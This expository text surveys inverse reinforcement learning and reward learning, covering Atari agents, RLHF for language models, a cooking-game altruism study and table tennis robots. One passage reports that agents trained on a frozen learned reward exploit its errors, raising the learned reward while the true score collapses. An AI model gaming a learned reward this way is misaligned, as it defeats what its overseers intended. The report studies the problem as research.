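Engineers chose the features that both of these bots used. A program that receives only the screen image has to learn its own features. Researchers usually test such programs on Atari games, which are simple to play but produce large inputs. They usually shrink the images, but four successive frames still contain 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated humanoid robot.

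Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, note that programs given the score already outperformed people on 70 percent of Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning method had reached human level on them. One difficulty is that rewards in games change abruptly, since a shot that misses by a pixel earns nothing. Another is that an expert may dodge an obstacle on either side, and a reward that gives similar credit to veering left and right can produce an agent that does a little of both and hits the obstacle.

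Tucker and colleagues used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which takes its reward from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's play from the learner's. The expert, a program trained on the true score, supplied eight demonstrations per game. With so few demonstrations, the classifier tended to memorise them and reject new play by the same expert. They reduced this problem by training the classifier on more of the learner's play, including play by earlier versions of the learner. They also tried compressing each frame into a short code, using a network designed to keep small objects such as a ball, which ordinary compression often lost.

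In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions did about as well as the expert. In the racing game Enduro, the expert scored over 400 points, while the unmodified method and random play both scored zero. The improved versions scored some points, but far fewer than the expert. They learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

### Ranked demonstrations

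Near-perfect demonstrations had not been enough to learn Enduro well. A year later, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did much better with poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator did nearly as well as possible, which tends to limit the learner to the demonstrator's level. Their method, T-REX, instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

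Let R(i) be the sum of the rewards that a neural network assigns to the frames of recording i. The network's probability that recording j is better than recording i is

P(j beats i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))).

Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(j beats i),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which j has the higher rank. The formula for P is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which statisticians use to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. It has the same exponential form as the maximum entropy model of route choice, with only two options to choose from.

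Suppose a player passes one, two and four cars in three recordings of a racing game, ranked from worst to best, and the reward is w points per car. If w is 0, every comparison has a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. If w is 1, the pairs differ by one, two and three points, which gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The loss falls to 0.31 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.49, so training raises w. Passing ten cars would then earn more reward than any of the recordings, and reinforcement learning would train an agent to pass as many cars as possible. The 2004 algorithm would instead train it to match the recordings' average of 2.3 cars.

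A ranking also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, which would be consistent with any single demonstration. Syed and Schapire's algorithm could beat the expert because engineers specified which features were good and which were bad. T-REX has to infer this from the ranking, and can get it wrong. If the better players in the recordings also stayed in the game longer, a reward for surviving would fit the ranking just as well as a reward for passing cars.

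#### Results in eight Atari games

For each game, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings from a program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, so for most games they cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings and assumed that a clip from a better recording was better. They covered the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network learning the reward could not use them. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

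In a second version, paid workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of recordings and chose the better one in each pair. The last column shows how often the majority choice agreed with the true scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by people | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
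| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it used the true ranking, and in five when it used the workers' ranking. These figures are for the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires the true score.

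The demonstrations were also weak. An expert game tester who recorded games for another study scored up to 19,844 in Beam Rider and 99,450 in Q\*bert, far above T-REX's scores. Brown and colleagues also tried recordings by novices in five games. T-REX more than doubled the best novice score in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse than the novices in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Like Hero, those two games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims at once.

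The researchers also compared the learned reward with the true scores. The two agreed well in five games, even for play much better than any demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, it matched the score poorly, but the agent still did extremely well because it had found a way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board repeatedly, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. The Q\*bert result is therefore weak evidence that T-REX had inferred what the game rewards.

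### Comparing clips during training

T-REX needs all its rankings before the agent starts to train. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained Atari agents using comparisons that people made during training. The agent played, a person watched two short clips and chose the better one, and a network learned a reward from the choices. This is easier for people than demonstrating, because a person who plays badly can still recognise good play. But in some games the agent never played well enough to produce clips worth preferring.

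Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to get the agent started:

1. An expert game tester plays a few games, and the agent learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long.
3. A neural network learns a reward from the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
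4. The agent trains on this reward while continuing to learn from the demonstrations.
5. The annotator compares clips of the agent's latest play, and the procedure returns to step 3.

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher game score. This made it possible to run many experiments and to separate the method's errors from people's errors.

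With only about 1,000 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. It outplayed the human expert in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it made no progress from comparisons without demonstrations. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt its performance because the expert was not very good at the game.

A comparison shows which of two clips is better but little about how much better. An annotator prefers a clip worth 11 points to one worth 10, and would give the same answer if the better clip were worth 100. The network can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only if it happens to see other comparisons that link those clips. This contributed to a poor result in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player shoots enemies and rescues divers. The comparisons did not capture how much more a player earns by surfacing with a full load of divers, and the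 agent never learned to surface. It scored about 500 points, while an agent trained on the true score reached 12,400.

### Exploiting the learned reward

Ibarz and colleagues then tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward from the network rose dramatically while the agent's game score collapsed.

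The agent had found behaviour that the network overrated. The network had learned from clips of an earlier agent's play, so its estimates for other kinds of play were less reliable, and reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour the network scores highest, even when that score is wrong. The network was also imprecise about when reward was earned. Its total over a thousand steps usually agreed well with the true score, but its estimates over a second or two were less accurate, and in some games an agent could collect the misplaced reward repeatedly.

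When the comparisons continued, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it as worse, and the network corrected its estimate. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily, but the researchers saw persistent exploitation only with a frozen reward. T-REX always uses a frozen reward, which may have contributed to its score of zero in Hero.

Some human annotators caused a separate problem by rewarding the wrong behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked clips as worse when the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction,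 which trapped it in repetitive movements that made no progress. Between 5 and 10 percent of the annotators' comparisons were simple mistakes, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers discovered all of this by plotting the learned reward alongside the game's score. In a task without a score, they would have only the learned reward, which rose in the three failed games.

Comparisons later became a standard way to train language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers at OpenAI used much the same steps as Ibarz and colleagues. People wrote example answers, and a language model learned to copy them. People then ranked several answers to each request, a reward network learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write answers that the network scored highly. The researchers also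 penalised the model for moving too far from the version trained on the example answers, which limits how far it can exploit the network's mistakes. The method suits this task because people can often say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer.

### Altruism in a cooking game

The Atari studies tried to recover a score that already existed. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a game to measure how much players care about helping someone else, which the game's score leaves out.

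Researchers adapted Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make onion soup in neighbouring kitchens. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The left chef can put an onion on a shared counter for the other, but this takes time away from making soup. Each player earns points only for their own soups. The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, they played the left chef, and a program that asked for help played the right chef.

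Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviations within each group, which were 0.28 and 0.21. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about 78 percent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 percent of the Latino participants.

Oliveira and colleagues then fitted a reward to each group's first-round play, using a version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a small neural network. They chose the features by hand, including the chef's position relative to the onions, the stove and the shared counter, and whether each chef was holding an onion. Both groups' rewards gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot. With that value set to 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from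 Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players. In six new kitchen layouts, the reward learned from Latino players still favoured sharing more.

#### From onions to money

In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the values would carry over to a different task. They simulated an agent with a regular income that decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. They replaced "the other agent has an onion" with "the other agent has money", kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08, and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The agent with the Latino players' values donated more often.

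A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a donation lets the other agent keep some money for one more step but raises the donor's chance of having none for a step by p. A step without money lowers the donor's reward by 2 points, 1 from the penalty and 1 from the lost value of having money. The donation is worthwhile if 2p is less than the value of the other agent having money, so p must be below 13.5 percent for one agent and below 4 percent for the other.

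The outcome therefore follows largely from two numbers and from the researchers' decision to treat onions as money. It shows that a reward is easier to move to a new task than a list of kitchen movements, provided someone matches up the features. The researchers didn't ask any participants to play the donation game, so the outcome doesn't show that the values were right for it. They acknowledge that people may behave differently there, and that players who shared an onion gave up only points, not money.

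Another result from the same experiment suggests that the values are not very stable. In the second round, the participants played the disadvantaged chef, and half of them received help from the program. In the third round, those who had received help shared significantly more than they had in the first, while the others shared about the same amount. A reward fitted to the first round does not include this effect, because none of its features records how others have treated the player.

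### Training on thousands of hours of play

Most recent game agents that learn from large collections of human play copy the players' actions rather than infer what the players want. *Pixels to Play* (2025) explains why copying is appealing. Reinforcement learning needs a reward from inside the game, such as the score, and someone has to write software to extract it, so most agents trained that way play only one game. An agent that copies players needs only pictures of the screen and the matching actions, which have the same form in every game.

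Videos of people playing games are plentiful but rarely include a record of the buttons pressed. *NitroGen* (2026) uses 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. According to *Cortex* (2026), the videos come from players who display a picture of their controller on the screen, and a trained model extracts the button presses from it. NitroGen learns by behavioural cloning alone. After being adapted to games it had not seen, it completed up to 52 percent more tasks than models trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) trained on more than 20,000 hours of play along with other computer use, and performed about twice as well in Minecraft as the best earlier specialist models.

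By December 2026, an agent of this kind could finish long commercial games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) presents a model that sees the screen, controls the keyboard and mouse, and was trained on more than 10,000 hours of play in 134 games. It completed the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, as well as an expansion that was not in its training data. The abstract describes training on gameplay and mentions no reward function. Zou says the agent's remaining failures come mainly from memory and learning during play, and no longer from basic control.

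One likely reason these players did better than the cloned drivers that drifted off the road is that thousands of hours of ordinary play contain many mistakes and recoveries, which were missing from a few minutes of careful driving. Some developers also add recoveries on purpose. *Cortex* describes a cloned player called P2P whose training data include human corrections, though these make up less than 1 percent of the annotated data.

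Other developers start with cloning and then add reinforcement learning, but they still don't infer the reward from the players. *Player-1* (2026) starts with 6,044 recordings of play and continues in 16 artificial games for practising skills such as aiming and driving. Programmers wrote the rewards for these games, basing them on facts the software can check.

In *SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the language model Gemini generates tasks for an agent in a new virtual world and scores its attempts. The agent can learn new skills there without further human play. These scores are closer to a learned reward, since nobody writes a formula for each task, but they come from Gemini's general training rather than from demonstrations of the task.

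Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes another way to avoid needing a separate reward for every task. The company, which develops models for robots, trained a model on internet video to play Minecraft and pursue many different goals. Users choose a goal only when the model plays, and the model did not train on those particular goals.

According to *PlayCraft* (2026), agents based on general-purpose models such as GPT-6 can play two- and three-dimensional games after reading a brief description. They work out the rules from screenshots and improve over repeated attempts. Because a person states the goal in words, no demonstration is needed to convey it.

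## Robot table tennis

A table tennis robot has to learn the movements themselves, whereas a videogame carries them out when the player presses a button. The robot also has to decide where to send the ball, because returning it safely to the same spot every time rarely wins. Researchers in Germany studied these two problems separately. They used human demonstrations to teach a robot arm to hit the ball, and inverse reinforcement learning to find out where a good player aims, but they never used the inferred reward to control a robot. The strongest robot player of 2026 learned its strokes in simulation.

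### A stroke stored as a spring

Mülling, Kober and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Select and Generalize Striking Movements in Robot Table Tennis*, recorded 25 forehand strokes on a seven-jointed robot arm that hung from the ceiling. A teacher held the arm and swung it at balls from a launcher, while the motors only cancelled the arm's weight. Software limited the arm's speed to protect the teacher, and a second person stood by at the emergency switch.

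A recorded stroke is useless if the next ball arrives a little higher or sooner. The program therefore stores each stroke as a *motor primitive*, a movement that it can adjust. Imagine that a spring pulls a joint towards a target angle, while a damper, like the one on a closing door, stops it from swinging past. An extra push, learned from the demonstration, gives the movement its shape. For one joint, the basic form is

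τv̇ = α(β(g − y) − v) + ηf(z), with τẏ = v.

Here y is the joint's angle, v is its speed multiplied by τ, g is the target angle, and a dot means the rate of change. The constants α and β set the strength of the damper and the spring. The push is f, and η scales it to the size of the movement. Doubling τ makes the same movement take twice as long. The clock z starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, and the push shrinks with it, so at the end only the spring and damper act. The joint therefore reaches its target even if something knocks it off course on the way.

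To learn the push, the program subtracts the effect of the spring and damper from the recorded movement. Suppose α is 4 and β, τ and η are all 1. At some moment the joint is 0.5 radians short of its target, moving at 1 radian per second and accelerating at 3 radians per second squared. The spring and damper alone would give 4 × (0.5 − 1) = −2, so the push must be 5. The program repeats this calculation throughout the recording and fits a smooth curve to the results.

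This form suits reaching for a cup better than hitting a ball, because the joint comes to rest at its target. Mülling and colleagues therefore attached the spring to a moving target. The target's path is a fifth-degree polynomial, which has just enough coefficients to fix the position, speed and acceleration at the start and at contact. Each of the seven joints has its own spring, but they share one clock, so they all reach their hitting positions at the same time.

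They also changed how the push is scaled. An earlier version multiplied it by the distance between the starting and final angles. If a joint moved by only 0.01 radians in the demonstration and a new ball requires 0.2, the push becomes 20 times as strong, which no real arm can follow. The new version uses the exponential of each distance, so the push becomes exp(0.2)/exp(0.01), or about 1.2, times as strong.

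### Blending 25 demonstrated strokes

For each new ball, the program needs 15 numbers: the angle and speed of every joint at contact, and the time to start the swing. It can calculate them from the ball's predicted flight or learn them by trial and error. In simulation, a program that learned them missed 95 percent of balls at first but eventually hit almost all.

The program then blends the stored strokes. If πᵢ(x) is the movement that stroke i recommends in situation x, the arm follows the weighted average

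π(x) = Σ γᵢπᵢ(x) / Σ γᵢ, where γᵢ = exp(θᵢφᵢ(x)).

The similarity φᵢ(x) is close to 1 if the new ball resembles the one in demonstration i, and close to 0 otherwise. The number θᵢ depends on how well the stroke from that demonstration has worked.

Suppose two strokes have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, and θ is 1 for both. Their weights are 2.23 and 1.49, so the first stroke contributes 60 percent of the movement. If the first stroke keeps sending balls off the table and its θ falls to 0, its weight drops to 1 and it contributes only 40 percent. The program can therefore stop using a poor demonstration without anyone identifying it.

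The researchers defined the reward for this learning as exp(−distance), where distance is measured in metres from the ball's landing point to the centre of the opponent's side. A ball that misses the table counts as 5 metres away, which gives a reward of almost zero. The demonstrations supplied the shapes of the strokes but no part of the reward, so this was imitation followed by reinforcement learning, without inverse reinforcement learning.

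The robot improved in all three tests:

| Who served | Balls returned before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher moving from side to side | 69% | 97% | 150 balls |
| Launcher fixed on a difficult spot | 0% | 79% | 60 balls |
| A person | 74.4% | 88% | 1 hour |

The first test used only 30 balls, so 97 percent means 29 returns and one miss. The average distance from the target also fell, from 1.9 to 0.6 metres, but mostly because the robot missed less often and each miss counts as 5 metres. Successful returns landed 0.46 metres from the target after practice, and the published averages imply roughly 0.5 metres before it. Practice therefore improved the robot's ability to get the ball onto the table more than its aim. Against the person, the longest run was nine returns.

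In simulation, blending about eight strokes also reduced the average error in the joints' speed at contact to 0.02 radians per second, from 0.05 when the robot used only the most promising stroke.

A blend of demonstrated strokes stays between them, which makes it fairly safe. The software would have stopped the arm if it came too close to the table or to its joint limits, but Mülling and colleagues never needed this safeguard. In the real tests the table was 80 centimetres away, out of the robot's reach. Staying between the demonstrated strokes also prevents the robot from discovering a really new one. Mülling and colleagues compare this to the high jump, where a program that blended the existing styles would not have invented the Fosbury flop.

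### What a winning player does differently

The arm always aimed for the centre of the opponent's side. Katharina Mülling (spelled Muelling in the paper) also led a study of where people aim. *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Muelling, Boularias and colleagues, 2014) recorded seven people playing against the same skilled opponent. Five rarely played table tennis, and two had trained in a club for at least eight years. Each played a cooperative game, a competitive game in which the opponent returned the ball nicely, and a fully competitive game.

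Sixteen cameras tracked markers on the players' upper bodies. The researchers coated the ball with a reflective powder to make it visible to the cameras, which added 2 grams to its normal weight of 2.7 grams. They also chose rackets that produced no spin, removing an important part of the game that club players practise a great deal.

Only one of the seven players beat the opponent, winning 41 of 75 rallies in the fully competitive game. The researchers treated this player as the expert. They used the other players' games and the expert's own cooperative game as examples of weaker play.

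#### The model of a match

In the model, a player makes one decision per stroke. The state includes where the incoming ball bounces, its speed and direction, the positions of both players, the opponent's movement and elbow position, and who served, if the stroke follows a serve. The action specifies where the return should land, its speed, and its angles.

The reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Nine measure how close the ball lands to the centre of each cell in a three-by-three grid on the opponent's side. Others measure the distance from the edges of the table and from the opponent's racket, and the ball's speed and angles. Others indicate whether the shot is a smash, goes towards the opponent's elbow or goes against the direction of the opponent's movement. The last feature is 1 for winning the rally and −1 for losing it.

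#### Inferring the reward without a dynamics model

The 2004 algorithm needs a dynamics model, which in table tennis would have to predict how a human opponent responds to every shot. Muelling and colleagues avoided this by using the other players' recordings as the available policies. When the algorithm needs the best policy for a set of weights, the program picks the recorded player who scores highest under those weights.

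They tried three methods. One was the 2004 projection algorithm with this change. Another resembles maximum entropy learning, but it assigns probabilities only to the weaker players' recorded rallies instead of to every possible rally.

The remaining method compares individual situations. For each of the expert's strokes, the program finds the most similar situations in the other players' games and compares the features of the next one to three strokes. Let d be the list of differences, added up over all the expert's strokes. The method chooses the weights w that maximise

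w·d − λ‖w‖²,

where λ penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = d/(2λ). If the expert's total is 12 higher than the others' on one feature and 6 lower on another, and λ is 10, the weights are 0.6 and −0.3.

Each weight is the difference between the expert's habits and other people's, multiplied by a constant. This makes the method quick and practical, but it cannot distinguish a habit that wins points from one the expert merely happens to have.

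#### How well the reward separated the players

The researchers left out one player at a time, inferred the reward from the rest, and used it to score the left-out player's strokes. They also held out 20 of the expert's rallies for comparison. The gaps below show how far each player's average reward fell short of the expert's, excluding the feature for winning and losing.

| Player | Points in the competitive game (player–opponent) | Gap, comparing situations | Gap, entropy method |
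|---|---|---|---|
| Naive 1 | 13–33 | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Naive 2 | 17–33 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Naive 3 | 10–33 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Naive 4 | 5–33 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Naive 5 | 17–33 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Skilled 1 | 20–33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Expert, playing cooperatively | not applicable | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The gaps broadly follow the players' skill, except that by this measure Naive 2 played almost like the expert and better than Skilled 1, who had years of club training. Muelling and colleagues suggest that Naive 2 chose good shots but often failed to execute them, while Skilled 1 hit the ball well but chose shots badly without spin. They also accept that the model may lack a feature that would separate Naive 2 from the expert.

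Both methods analysed in detail showed four significant differences between the expert and the other players. The expert preferred different areas of the table, hit the ball more sharply across to the opponent's backhand, placed it further to the side of the opponent's racket, and played more often against the opponent's movement. Ball speed, distance from the table's edges and distance from the opponent along the length of the table did not differ significantly.

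In their conclusion, Muelling and colleagues also name flat shots as a key element of the expert's strategy. Flatness had a large weight, but the difference between players was far from significant, with p-values of 0.26 and 0.73. The other findings are not very secure either, because the researchers tested ten features and report no correction for multiple tests. The strict Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Only playing against the opponent's movement would meet that threshold, and with only one of the two methods.

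Two strokes before the end of a rally, the expert stood out most for hitting sharply to the backhand side. On the last stroke, the expert stood out for hitting the ball far from the opponent's racket. Muelling and colleagues conclude that the expert first forced the opponent into the backhand corner and then played to the other side. Naive 2 and Skilled 1 also hit to the backhand, but didn't then play to the other side.

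These results come from one expert playing one opponent. The preference for the backhand side may reflect that opponent's weakness, which the model does not represent, and different shots might work better against another opponent.

#### The reward stayed off the robot

Muelling and colleagues used the inferred reward only to analyse play and left its use on their table tennis robot to future work. They therefore carried out the first step of apprenticeship learning, inferring a reward from demonstrations, but not the second, learning a policy that maximises it. Their results show that a reward can be used to rank recorded players, but not that a player who maximised that reward would win.

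### One goal and several styles

The strategy study treated differences from the expert as faults. But good players can also differ because they prefer different styles, and a single reward fitted to all of them may describe none of them well. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward in two:

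Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢSᵢ.

R₀ is the task reward shared by all styles, Sᵢ is the extra reward for style i, and αᵢ is that style's weight. Neural networks represent the rewards. For each style, the program trains a policy and a reward together by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It also penalises the difference between each style's total reward and the shared one, so that R₀ captures whatever the styles have in common.

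Suppose the total rewards for a topspin, a push and a slice all give 5 points for hitting the ball, and give 2, 0 and −2 points respectively for brushing the racket upwards. The shared reward then gives 5 points for a hit and 0 for brushing upwards, and the style rewards keep the 2, 0 and −2.

The demonstrations alone do not determine this split. Adding a point to the shared reward and subtracting one from every style reward would leave all three totals unchanged, so the behaviour would stay the same. The penalty rules this out by keeping the style rewards small, which reflects Chen and colleagues' assumption that experts put the task before their style. If all the demonstrators had the same bad habit, it would end up in the shared reward.

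Chen and colleagues report that the method recovered the shared reward and the style rewards, and imitated the different styles, in two simulated tasks and in table tennis strokes on a real robot. Unlike the 2014 study, theirs used inferred rewards to train a robot. But the styles were ways of hitting the ball, and the robot did not learn where to place it to beat an opponent.

### Google DeepMind's robot of 2024

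*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that can play full matches against people. Its industrial arm moves on rails along and towards the table. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played before. It beat all the beginners, won 55 percent of matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against the most advanced.

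The robot had 17 skills, such as a forehand with topspin or a return of a serve with underspin, each controlled by a small neural network. Every time the opponent hit the ball, a higher-level program chose one of these skills. It relied on records of how well each skill worked against similar balls, hand-written rules for simple strategies, and estimates that it updated during the match as it learned about the opponent.

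D'Ambrosio and colleagues recorded a small amount of play between people and used the position, speed and spin of the balls as starting points in a simulator. There the robot learned its own strokes, rather than copying human ones, through reinforcement learning with a reward designed by an engineer. Each basic forehand or backhand policy took about 2.4 billion simulation steps. The researchers then let the robot play people, added the new ball data to the collection, and trained it again.

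A simulator can produce every physically possible ball, but most of them never occur in a match. Using human data saves the robot from wasting time practising those. However, the robot could not learn from this data how a stroke should look. It sometimes used a backhand posture for balls on its forehand side, so the researchers had to add a reward for starting in the right pose. In the 2013 study, the posture came from the teacher's demonstrations.

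### A robot that beats professionals

Ace, a robot built by Sony AI, has since gone much further. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals, as Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of its matches against professionals between February and April 2026:

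| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

Ace won at least one match against seven of these eight players. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, report eight of nine, possibly because they counted Shiomi's two sessions separately. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around fiftieth among men. Ace's results were also better against women than against men, though each player faced it only once or twice.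 The professionals had never played Ace before their first session, so they had little chance to find its weaknesses.

According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation and used them on the real robot without further training. Human demonstrations helped to design the robot's body rather than its policy. Mukai and colleagues recorded the racket movements of two advanced players to decide how far the arm had to reach, and used measurements of elite play to set its speed. The robot can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds and move its racket at 22 metres per second.

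After the 2025 matches against people, Sony AI added the opponents' shots to the simulated training, as DeepMind did with its system. The matches also showed that the simulator had applied too much air resistance to very fast balls, so real smashes flew further than it predicted.

Engineers continued to write the reward. When stronger opponents left Ace less time to react, the engineers added a term that encouraged it to move early to where it would hit the ball. Some of its habits still differ from those of human players. For example, it tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce, even when stepping back would be better. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says this behaviour emerged from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it.

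Ace's success depends more on hitting the ball than on choosing where to send it. Its latest network can aim left, middle or right, with topspin, backspin or whatever spin it selects. In matches, the program samples from these nine combinations to make Ace less predictable. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill, and that tactics and strategy still have room for improvement.

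Because Ace is so fast, people playing close to it at first wore helmets, pads and glasses. They stopped using some of this equipment only after further testing and safety certification. Ace's matches follow the official rules except for some safety changes, such as a ban on entering the opponent's side of the court.

### Learning where to aim through self-play

The stroke is harder for humanoid robots because they also have to keep their balance. *HITTER* (2025) combines a program that predicts the ball's flight with a whole-body controller trained by reinforcement learning. It sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with people, but the paper leaves championship-level play against skilled opponents to future work.

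Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, trained a humanoid robot to compete, teaching it to hit the ball before teaching it to choose targets. It first learned to send simulated balls to any requested spot, then practised in rallies against a copy of itself, with random targets. Finally, the researchers froze its hitting skill and trained a second network to choose one of nine landing areas for each shot.

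This second network learned from self-play, without demonstrations. It earned 1 point for winning a rally and lost 1 for losing one. A legal return earned 0.02, and early in training, hitting the chosen area earned up to another 0.02. The reward included no term for the opponent's position or any tactic.

In simulation, the learned strategy won 89 percent of points against a robot that always aimed for the centre, 82 percent against one that aimed at random, and 73 percent against one that always aimed for the area furthest from its opponent. All the robots used the same strokes, so only their choice of target could explain the difference. Maximising distance alone was therefore a poor strategy, at least between these simulated robots. This is a reason for caution about the reward inferred in 2014, in which sideways distance from the opponent was one of the clearest signs of the expert.

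The learned strategy resembles the human expert's. It tends to direct shots away from the opponent and to alternate sides. Muelling and colleagues had argued that a reward based only on winning and losing would be unsuitable for teaching an artificial player, because it comes too late and there are too many situations to explore. Dong and colleagues made such a reward workable by training the strokes first, reducing each decision to nine choices, and having the robots play a very large number of simulated rallies.

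On a real table, the humanoid beat a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. It depended on external cameras to track the ball and the player, and its model of the ball's flight ignored spin. All three games were against the same player, so they do not show how the strategy would work against a different style of play.

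## What demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward

The table tennis researchers could not tell which of the expert's habits won points and which the expert merely happened to have. Every method that infers a reward has some version of this problem, because many rewards produce the same behaviour. Often it doesn't matter which one the program picks, but in a new situation, two rewards that fitted the recordings equally well can lead to opposite actions.

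### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, as Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, because it makes every policy optimal. A year earlier, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had described a large family of changes to a reward that never affect the best policy. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add

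γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to a next state s′. Over a whole run, this *potential shaping* adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

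Suppose γ is 0.9, the right lane has a potential of 10 and the other lanes have a potential of 0. Moving into the right lane then earns 9 points, each further step there loses 1, and leaving it loses 10. If a car moves right and stays, its discounted losses are 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which add up to 9 and cancel the gain. If it leaves on the next step, the discounted loss is 0.9 × 10, which is also 9. Together, these rewards have no effect on the driving, although someone reading them would think that the driver had strong feelings about the right lane.

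More data does not remove this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an expert who sometimes chooses worse actions, with a probability that depends on how much worse they are. Even if the learner knows all these probabilities exactly, they determine the reward only up to a potential. The note credits the result partly to Magnac and Thesmar, who published it in econometrics in 2002.

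A perfect expert's actions determine at most which policies are best. A noisy expert reveals more, because its occasional second choices show how the other actions compare. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a noisy expert's choices can determine how the reward ranks all policies.

### A stalled car in the right lane

Suppose a driver always uses the right lane, which is empty, while the middle lane has some traffic. One possible reward gives 1 point for each second in the right lane and has no penalty for collisions. Another subtracts 100 points for a collision, whatever the lane. If the middle lane carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision each second, the right lane is better by 1 point per second under the first reward and by 0.1 under the second, so both rewards fully explain the driver's choice.

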